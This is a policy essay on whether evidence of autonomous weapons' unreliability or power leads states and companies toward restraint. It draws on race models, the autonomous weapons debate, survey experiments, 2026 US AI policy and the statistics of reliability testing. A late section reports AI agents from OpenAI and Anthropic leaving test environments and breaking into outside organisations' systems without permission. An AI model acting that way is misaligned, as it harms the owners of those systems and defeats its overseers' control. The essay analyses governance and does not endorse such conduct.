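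In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see the same fear of falling behind in American policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it, and President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI "wins". Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They think China does not yet appear determined to race, and they warn the United States against provoking a race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise warns that governments afraid of American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace.

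Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that an even greater danger, one that threatened everybody, would not stop the race. In a simplified version of his model, the first state to deploy a technology wins 10 points if it works, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a disaster in which both states lose 100 points.

| What happens | Average result for one state |
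|---|---|
| It deploys first | 6 − 40 = −34 |
| Its rival deploys first | 0 − 40 = −40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 |

A state that expects its rival to deploy is 6 points better off going first. The advantage is still 6 if the disaster takes away 1,000 points instead of 100, because the state suffers the same loss whether or not it goes first. Tan concludes that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would not slow such a race, since the prize for winning would remain.

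Both states would still prefer the bottom row. Tan describes a rival model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. The numbers above easily meet that condition, since the loss is 40 points and the advantage is 6. Tan replies that their model applies to the choice before a race begins, while his applies to a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. On this reasoning, fear of a shared disaster cannot stop a race that has begun, though it can prevent one.

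A weapon that shoots its owner's troops does not have this problem, because the loss falls on the army that deployed it and doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, which would create a similar private loss by law. The other is to share the winner's gains, which makes coming second less frightening.

Tan suggests that races to build autonomous weapons may follow the same pattern, but his assumptions fit those races less well than the race to AGI. An army that fields a new drone a year late has not usually lost everything, and a faulty drone does not endanger the whole world. His assumptions also fit the nuclear standoff of 1962 poorly. A government that struck first could expect retaliation rather than a prize, so there was no advantage for fear to outweigh.

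### Wanting a weapon and fearing its use

Those who rely on danger can reply that a rival may want a technology and still fear the consequences of anyone using it. Kennedy resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1962 and signed the treaty banning them in 1963, though he wanted the bomb throughout. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that cooperation on AI is realistic if the leading countries come to understand the risks of racing. The reply is persuasive about limits on use, but it gives less reason to expect states to go without a weapon altogether.

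The two nuclear episodes suggest that whether fear leads to a race or an agreement depends on whether people think more weapons would protect them. The Soviet tests of 1961 made Americans afraid of falling behind, and a country can respond to that fear by building more. The missile crisis showed both leaders how easily they could die together, without either side revealing a more powerful bomb. More bombs would not have protected them. The same demonstration of an AI weapon could produce either fear, depending on whether its audience thinks owning one would make them safe.

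To separate the effects, a researcher would need to record both what states buy and what limits they accept after a demonstration. If the demonstration only starts a race, spending should rise without new limits. If it only frightens people, states should accept limits without changing their spending. If states both spend more and accept limits, that would support the reply, but a researcher who counted only treaties or only budgets would miss it. Documents written before each decision would help show whether officials feared defeat or mutual ruin, since leaders may give nobler reasons afterwards.

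An experiment could test the same idea more cleanly. Researchers could give every official in a study the same account of a powerful AI weapon, then tell a random half that rivals will soon have it and that owning one provides no defence. They would ask all the officials separately about funding the weapon and about a treaty to limit its use. If shared vulnerability builds coalitions, the officials given the extra information should support the treaty more than the others do. If the information mainly raises support for funding, the evidence of the weapon's power has made officials want it more.

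## The case that unreliability is a weak basis for restraint

Fixing a weapon's faults can make officials want it, just as a frightening demonstration can. People who doubt that unreliability is a good basis for restraint make two arguments. The first is that the objection lasts only until the technology improves. If critics object that machines mistake civilians for soldiers, their objection no longer applies once a better machine can tell them apart. The second is that states decide which weapons to give up based on military advantage, so a fault matters only while it makes the weapon less useful.

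### An objection that engineers can answer

Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually start with the danger to civilians. They argue that machines cannot follow the principle of distinction, the rule in the laws of war that requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), ask other supporters of a ban to rely less on this argument because it has a "possible expiration date". They agree that software cannot yet recognise a civilian and probably won't for a long time, since who counts as one depends on social context and judgement. But if it ever can, governments that objected only to misidentification will no longer have a reason to object.

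In the 1990s, campaigners used the same argument to win a ban on anti-personnel landmines, which they described as weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. They later made the same argument about cluster munitions. It is less suited to software, because an army can update all its drones overnight, while an ordinary mine stays as indiscriminate as it was when it was buried.

Rosert and Sauer also see drawbacks that would exist even if the technology never improved. Opponents of a ban can offer to use the weapons only where civilians are unlikely to be, such as the high seas or a marked zone. That would still be restraint, though it would disappoint campaigners. An argument based on protecting civilians also implies that machines may freely kill soldiers, a view Rosert and Sauer reject.

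The early debate at the United Nations shows that similar worries about a technology can lead to calls either to fix it or to restrain it. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount that in 2010 a UN investigator, Philip Alston, responded to the prospect of lethal robots by recommending safety standards, reliability tests and clear accountability. Three years later his successor, Christof Heyns, asked governments for national moratoriums. A developer could meet most of Alston's recommendations and then deploy its weapons, but could not deploy them while complying with a moratorium.

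### Human dignity as the alternative

Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. They argue that a machine that selects and kills people reduces them to data points, because it does not understand what taking a life means. This objection covers soldiers as well as civilians, and it holds even if the machine never picks the wrong target.

Critics reply that the victim is dead either way. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society in which no one bears the burden of killing may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. Critics also find "dignity" vague. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes one attempt to make it more precise, based on Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. Rosert and Sauer add that the laws of war already depend on vague ideas, including proportionality and even the definition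 of a civilian.

Sharkey (2018) sorts objections to autonomous weapons into three types: doubts about whether the technology can comply with the law, claims that killing requires human judgement, and fears about global stability and the likelihood of war. Better engineering could remove the doubts about compliance, but it would not answer the claims about human judgement and may strengthen the fears about stability, since dependable weapons make it easier to start a war. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes a great deal about performance and finds the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings stronger than critics have admitted, but he still concludes that it is unethical.

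Rosert and Sauer argue that dignity would appeal to the public, citing polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. They describe the public's reaction as mostly visceral. The percentages alone don't show whether people would feel the same about a machine that made no mistakes.

Governments have heard the moral argument. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes a joint appeal that called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". Soon afterwards, 152 states voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. But some states could have voted for it because they feared malfunctions or wanted more discussion. Campaigners can also use both arguments, as Human Rights Watch does by including dignity and doubts about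 machines' judgement among its objections.

The dignity argument lasts longer than the unreliability argument, but it doesn't appeal to an army's self-interest. A general whose drones work perfectly loses nothing by violating the dignity of the enemy soldiers they kill, unless he has moral objections or his country's voters or allies object.

### A machine that behaves better than a soldier

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose work the US Army has partly funded, believes that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he compares machines with real soldiers rather than perfect ones, citing a 2006 US Army report on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per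 cent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. These findings are also a problem for the dignity argument, because a human who decides to kill may have very little respect for the victim.

Arkin thinks machines could avoid several causes of such behaviour. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a speeding car because waiting could get him killed. A robot could wait, since its army would lose only a machine. Robots would not seek revenge for dead friends. They might also have better sensors, combine information faster, and report abuses by the soldiers beside them.

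The survey shows how badly people can behave, but not that machines would do better. Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation, and his list of unsolved problems includes telling fighters from civilians, which campaigners say machines cannot do. A calm robot could still carry out an unlawful order. Even if machines did better on average, Scharre's worry that a whole fleet could fail at once for the same reason would remain. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin accepts that success will come "not soon and not easily". He envisions robots working alongside soldiers on narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers.

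Arkin is therefore an ally of restraint for now. In his contribution to Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he supports a moratorium on developing and deploying these weapons until they can protect civilians better than soldiers do, and he would accept a ban if that proved impossible. But if the weapons meet that standard, he thinks the same concern for civilians may give armies a moral duty to use them, as Human Rights Watch once argued about precision-guided weapons in cities.

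Suppose soldiers wrongly fire on 5 civilians in every 1,000 encounters and a machine wrongly fires on 8. Arkin, Rosert, Sauer and a cautious general can all oppose deploying the machine. If engineers cut its errors to 3, the machine meets Arkin's condition for ending the moratorium, and the general has one fewer reason to wait. Rosert and Sauer would still object, but with fewer allies.

This reasoning works less well against the complaint that nobody can check how reliable the machine is, because someone has to show that its error rate is 3 in 1,000 and will stay the same in the next war.

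### What states have been willing to give up

The argument from military advantage relies more on history than on forecasts about technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties, and explains their results by how desirable and how feasible each limit was.

Desirability depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or the social order. Feasibility depends on how many states have to take part and whether they can agree on a clear line, keep to it, and see whether others are keeping to it. Scharre and Lamberth regard military value as the most important influence on desirability, and find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective.

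The crossbow is the classic example of a failed weapons ban. A church council banned its use against Christians in 1139, but the weapon worked so well that armies were using it widely within a few decades. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, yet the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage.

Poison gas is harder for the sceptics to explain. Even the threat of gas is useful, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and aim. Yet most states have given gas up, partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because they expect enemies to retaliate with it. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think it is too simple to say that states ban only useless weapons.

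Japan's rulers came close to abandoning an effective weapon when they faced no such threat. After one family took control of the country in 1603, the government took charge of gunmaking and ordered so few guns that some gunsmiths turned to making swords. These limits lasted about 250 years, until American warships arrived and Japan had to rearm. Guns had worked well throughout that period, but Japan had no rival who used them.

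Sceptics who cite this history against evidence of unreliability overlook part of the framework. A missile that often misses has less military value, and if its misses kill civilians, it is also more horrible. Unreliability therefore makes a limit more desirable in two ways, and the finding that states give up ineffective weapons partly shows that evidence of poor performance matters. But the same reasoning supports the claim that objections based on unreliability are temporary, since making the missile accurate both raises its military value and makes it less horrible.

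Evidence of unreliability does less to make restraint feasible. "No gas" is a clear rule, but "no weapon that misidentifies more than 5 civilians in 1,000" would require governments to agree on a test and repeat it after every update. Scharre and Lamberth find that rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances and not others tend to break down in war, as the limits on submarines and bombing did. A rule based on dignity might be easier to state. Kahn (2022) calls the view that no automated system should decide to kill a human "Prohibitionism" and says it has clear policy implications.

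Monitoring either rule would be hard. A bomb that chooses its own target may look the same as one that doesn't, and a government could install forbidden software after inspectors left. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. There is no equivalent measurement for AI, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet conclusive enough to satisfy all experts.

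There are two ways around this problem. First, an army that holds back out of self-interest, as in the threshold model, doesn't need an inspector. Second, states could limit something visible. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones, regardless of how capable their software is. Such a ban would not lapse when the software improved, but states would also have to give up ordinary remote-controlled ones, which many states now depend on.

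The history may also understate what evidence of unreliability can do. Scharre and Lamberth look mainly at weapons that somebody tried to control. If an army tests a weapon, finds that it doesn't work and quietly drops it, no treaty follows and the case never enters the record.

### Whether a public failure tells armies anything new

A sceptic could also argue that unreliability does produce restraint, but that publicity about it adds little. Armies already quietly reject weapons that fail too often, and they learn about faults from test ranges, accident reports and soldiers' complaints. By the time a journalist or campaigner demonstrates a fault, the army has probably either fixed it or decided to accept it.

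That is persuasive where the buyer is well informed, has time to test, and will suffer if the weapon fails. Many buyers don't fit that description, and some have been misled. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a belief in AI's superhuman precision or reliability can make dangerous uses look safe. They expect such beliefs to become more accurate as armies gain experience, but by then the systems may be hard to remove. Public evidence could help even if an army would eventually have learned the same thing itself, because the army would learn it before it depended on the system.

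Other buyers are in a hurry. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as part of a push for "wartime‑speed" adoption. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy (Department of War, 2026) requires its leading projects to show progress every month and users to demonstrate them within six months.

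Officials who watch a successful demonstration every month learn what a system can do, but much less about how often it fails, though early trials by users may well expose faults. More evidence of faults may also not be enough to slow a hurried buyer. Hegseth already accepts that the technology is imperfect, so a critic would have to show that the faults will do more harm than the delay.

A third group of buyers knows about the faults but lets other people suffer the harm. Scharre and Lamberth's history of poison gas shows similar indifference, although the gas worked as intended. Nazi Germany used it extensively, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, used it on his own people without fearing retribution. Proof that a weapon kills the wrong people will not restrain a government like that unless someone punishes it for the harm.

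Several of the diplomats Blanchard and Goussac interviewed expect no progress on rules for autonomous weapons until such a weapon causes a clear, high-profile humanitarian disaster. Governments already know in principle that these weapons could fail, so a disaster would add urgency more than knowledge. This is only a forecast, and a disaster that severe would probably show the weapon's power as well as its unreliability.

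### Predictions for a better machine

If governments adopted a rule restricting autonomous weapons while they were still unreliable, habit and stigma might sustain it after the weapons improved. Scharre and Lamberth note that states can find it easier to ban a weapon before their forces depend on it and officials have a stake in defending it. They also find that successful bans make later ones more likely, as ancient rules against poison did for modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. But states hesitate to give up a technology whose eventual value they don't know.

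The competing views make different predictions about a weapon that comes to make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

| View | What should happen as the weapon improves | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability is a sound basis | Armies keep their limits, because they still cannot foresee or check what the weapon does, or because a rule has taken hold | Armies drop their limits as soon as test results improve |
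| The objection expires | Governments that objected to mistakes give up their opposition, while those that objected to machines killing people maintain it | Both groups give up together, or neither does |
| Military advantage decides | Armies deploy the weapon whatever reason critics gave, unless they fear retaliation in kind | States give up a useful weapon although a rival has it and they fear no retaliation |

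Rosert and Sauer expect a better argument to preserve opposition that would otherwise fade. But if military advantage determines whether states show restraint, their argument will work no better than the old one once the weapon is good enough to win battles. A case in which restraint ended after the weapon was fixed would fit both views, unless the record also showed whether people who had objected on moral grounds still opposed it.

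The order of events also helps show why an army lifted its limits on a weapon. If it lifted them after the weapon passed new tests, the repair is a likely cause. If it lifted them when a war began and the old faults were still present, the likely cause is that the weapon had become more valuable, since it was no more reliable than before.

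## Which kind of evidence has moved opinion and governments

To test what changes people's opinions, researchers can run a survey experiment. They give random groups of people different descriptions of the same weapon and compare the answers, so a clear difference between groups probably comes from the descriptions. The comparison for governments is rougher, because nobody can repeat a war with a more accurate weapon to see who drops their objections. It relies on what officials and companies did in 2026, as AI systems showed both new skills and new faults, and on the reasons they gave.

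### What changes the public's mind

*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports an early experiment with Americans. Among those who read nothing in favour of autonomous weapons, 48 per cent opposed them, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Support was higher among those who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and Horowitz concludes that public opposition is "contextual". Lushenko (2026) notes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that competition with other countries also raised support. Critics of relying on evidence of danger would expect both evidence of the weapons' power and worry about rivals to have this effect.

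The experiment did not test how bad news about the weapons would affect opinion. Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, complained in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons. None involved civilian deaths or "robots going haywire". Horowitz replied that he had tested arguments for the weapons because people already disliked them. He strongly suspected that opposition would grow if people read that the weapons were worse than the alternatives. He also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country.

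Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, directly tested how error rates affect people's preferences. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated force preparing to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone with a remote pilot or one that chose its own targets. Each group read a different account of how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents, and everyone then said which drone they preferred.

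The researchers reported the effects as changes in odds, which are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not. The first percentage in the table comes from the study, and the other three are rough conversions from the odds.

| What the group read about errors | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
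| Nothing | | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.0 times as high | About 13% |
| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | 10.2 times as high | About 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 1.2 times as high, which could be chance | About 66% |

These results support both sides of the argument about unreliability. Beliefs about errors clearly mattered, since information about errors moved people far more than any other information in the experiment. But a modest advantage for the machine was enough to raise its support from a small minority to a majority. Rosert and Sauer fear that opposition based on mistakes will fade in this way. About a third of people still preferred the human pilot when the machine was much safer, so some opposition might remain after the errors are fixed.

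The results also suggest that new evidence of failure may have little effect on public opinion, because 93 per cent of the uninformed group already chose the human pilot. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. A campaigner who publicises a fault is therefore mostly telling people what they already assume, while evidence that the machine works well could change many more minds.

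Rosendorf and colleagues tested two other objections. Telling people that officers would be held to account for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. A month later, the researchers asked the same people about human dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. They found limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed to the autonomous drone. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about errors, because researchers can randomly assign an error rate but not how much someone cares about dignity.

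Every participant had to pick a drone for a strike that was going ahead. Choosing the human-piloted drone counts as restraint because it keeps human control, but the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have cancelled the strike or supported a treaty. The insurgents had no autonomous drones, so the scenario also left out the pressure to keep up with a rival.

Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran a follow-up in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, whose governments do not all trust each other. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Evidence of unreliability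 seems to affect opinion similarly across countries, which a coalition of rivals would need. By the same logic, evidence that the weapons had improved would also affect opinion in all of them.

Other work finds more lasting objections. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, report that moral conviction about autonomous weapons is common, but that some attitudes depend on results, especially how well the weapons protect civilians. In an American experiment by Allison, Herzog and Sukin, people preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* explains that the type of weapon still mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same, which gives some support to the idea that stigma works separately from performance.

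People do not always assume that more autonomy means more errors. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative American sample and found that shifting control from a human to a machine had little effect on trust in the system's reliability. Rosendorf's respondents may have answered differently because they judged two drones side by side. Zwald and colleagues also found that people blamed a drone's operator less for mistakenly killing civilians when the drone had more autonomy. If that blame does not shift to anyone else, an army could face less public pressure over deaths caused by its least supervised weapons.

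A large survey gives reason to doubt that fear of AI always builds support for restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a January 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. It compares support for six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to killing without human control. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. But people who thought AI was riskier were more supportive of military AI overall, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity.

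This was a survey of existing beliefs, so it cannot show that raising alarm about AI would raise support for military AI. It does suggest that campaigners should not assume worried people are on their side. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI is beneficial. Jungherr and colleagues think people may form this belief through everyday experience with civilian products. If so, a chatbot that often makes things up could reduce public support for military AI more than a report about drones would, though the survey did not test this.

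### What changes an officer's mind

Public opinion may matter less than the views of the people who test and command the weapons. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including how precise the system was, how many civilians it killed and which other countries had it. The officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

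| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Machine has full control | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

This comes closest to directly comparing evidence of failure with fear of a rival, because the same officers considered both. Their trust changed with the system's precision but not with who else had the technology. A few officers said they felt less confident when China had the system. One reasoned that China might also have developed ways to counter it, which is a worry about whether the system would keep working rather than a reason to catch up.

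Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust more than precision did. After allowing for the other features, the highest number of deaths cut trust by 0.31 compared with a system that killed at most two civilians, while the highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with the lowest. In the threshold model, an army might ignore harm to foreign civilians, but these officers at least said they would not. One officer, however, was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

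Officers' low trust does not show that they would refuse to use the system, because in the scenario the army had already adopted it and they could only say how they felt about it. Even the least precise systems scored above the midpoint of the trust scale. Lushenko also found that trust rose by about 0.1 when the system was subject to international regulation. Rules could therefore restrain the use of a weapon while making officers more comfortable with having it.

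*Trust but verify*, Lushenko's shorter account of the study for the Modern War Institute, reports more than 800 ratings from a small sample of nearly 100 officers, who are not representative of the US military. A month later, he repeated the experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. Once these cadets take command, the same evidence of unreliability may produce less caution, unless experience has changed their minds.

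Ministers weigh public opinion and officers' trust alongside secret test results, budgets, allies and what they think an enemy is building. A questionnaire leaves out most of those other factors, so the experiments are better at showing what people care about than at predicting what a government will do.

### Washington's response to powerful models

In 2026 officials and executives had to make real decisions, but nobody randomly assigned the evidence they saw. New skills and new faults often appeared in the same models within weeks of each other. Timing is therefore weak evidence of what caused a decision. The reasons people gave in public are better evidence, though still imperfect.

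On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
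2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord refers to both power and unreliability. It mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, which arise from what a model can do. It also calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", which is a concern about control. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

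Trump himself made neither his main theme. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the agreement "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, but that is a journalist's interpretation. Trump presented it as proof that the industry could govern itself, and on the same day he promised not to "stifle" AI.

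The accord contains little restraint. As Mascellino describes it, the companies agreed to find and fix problems, and the accord imposes no new legal requirements. It does not oblige anyone to delay a model or keep one off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits could lead to restraint if an auditor finds a fault nobody can fix, but only if the company acts on the finding.

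Anthropic went further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how well a model's goals match what its makers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

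The release policy responds to what customers might do with a capable model, so it counts as a response to evidence of power. The delay in training was partly about whether the model would do as intended, which is a question of reliability, and partly about security. Both measures are forms of restraint, but the delay is a minor one. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

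The clearest case of a government responding to AI's power concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in it. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The NSA's reasons are not public, but unreliability is an unlikely explanation because the research had succeeded.

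The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks. Restricting access is a form of restraint, though less than the NSA reportedly wanted. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Countries that fear a rival usually make the same objection to limiting missiles.

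Governments can also respond to a threat by defending themselves against it. An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to work with companies to "harden" information systems against outside threats, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order also aimed to develop American AI capabilities and reduce regulation the administration considered burdensome. Officials cited danger to justify stronger defences and more AI.

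### The armed forces speed up

While these measures mildly limited civilian models, the US military was trying to adopt AI faster, and a June order was meant to help. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its stated purpose is to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts, which concerns organisation rather than AI's power or faults. Nine days before the memo, governments in Geneva had agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons.

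A command does not have to weaken safeguards, and it could set common tests for drones that the services now buy separately. But it will also give some officials a career interest in autonomous weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth found that such interests can make a later ban harder.

The contrast with the companies is limited because frontier models and military drones are different products, and Anthropic can delay a model without affecting drones. But the contrast does count against a simple version of the case for danger, in which more impressive AI makes the whole government more cautious. In the same year, one part of the American government reportedly asked for a pause in research while another planned a new command for autonomous warfare.

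### The July attack and its aftermath

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed both skill and disobedience. California's lawsuit relies heavily on the disobedience. Its complaint about inadequate safeguards resembles a product-defect claim, the kind of case that Raji and colleagues expected existing law to handle more easily than a general fear of AI. But the attorney general also cited danger, so it is unclear from his words which concern would have been enough.

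The political response was broader because OpenAI was not the only company affected. Mascellino notes that the accord's wording on unintended hacking followed disclosures by three of the companies that signed it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. In the threshold model, evidence of a fault that several competitors share is the kind most likely to hold a coalition together, because no company can treat it as a rival's problem. The coalition agreed to audits but did not agree to hold anything back.

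OpenAI's own conduct was mixed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This did not delay any model. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, OpenAI also launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life.

That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives had evidence of unreliability before July, and it did not persuade them to hold back. The lawsuit could still impose restraint if the court bars OpenAI from running such tests until somebody can show that the agents will stay contained, but an order for better safeguards would only require a repair.

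## Whether testing can remove the doubt

If a court ordered OpenAI to stop such tests until somebody could show that its agents would stay contained, the court would have to decide how many runs without an escape were enough. An army choosing a weapon has the same problem. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An unreliable weapon can have a clean run by luck, so testers usually rule out only those failure rates that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. They call this 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a failure rate of p, they therefore need enough clean trials to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 0.05.

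Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and the denominator is close to −p when p is small, so n, the number of clean trials, is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 4,700 trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

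Testing can therefore expose an unreliable weapon much faster than it can show that a weapon is reliable. A weapon that fails in one of every ten trials on average has about a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 29 trials, which an army could run in a week. Scharre's hypothetical weapon, which attacks friendly forces in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, has about a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without doing so.

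Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse on that measure.

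These figures assume no deaths. If there are deaths, the company has to estimate the death rate, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

The size of the fleet matters a great deal, as the software engineer Derek Jones pointed out on a mailing list about system safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The correction is fair, but no company has 100,000 test cars, so it would have to sell the cars before finding out whether they were safe enough to sell.

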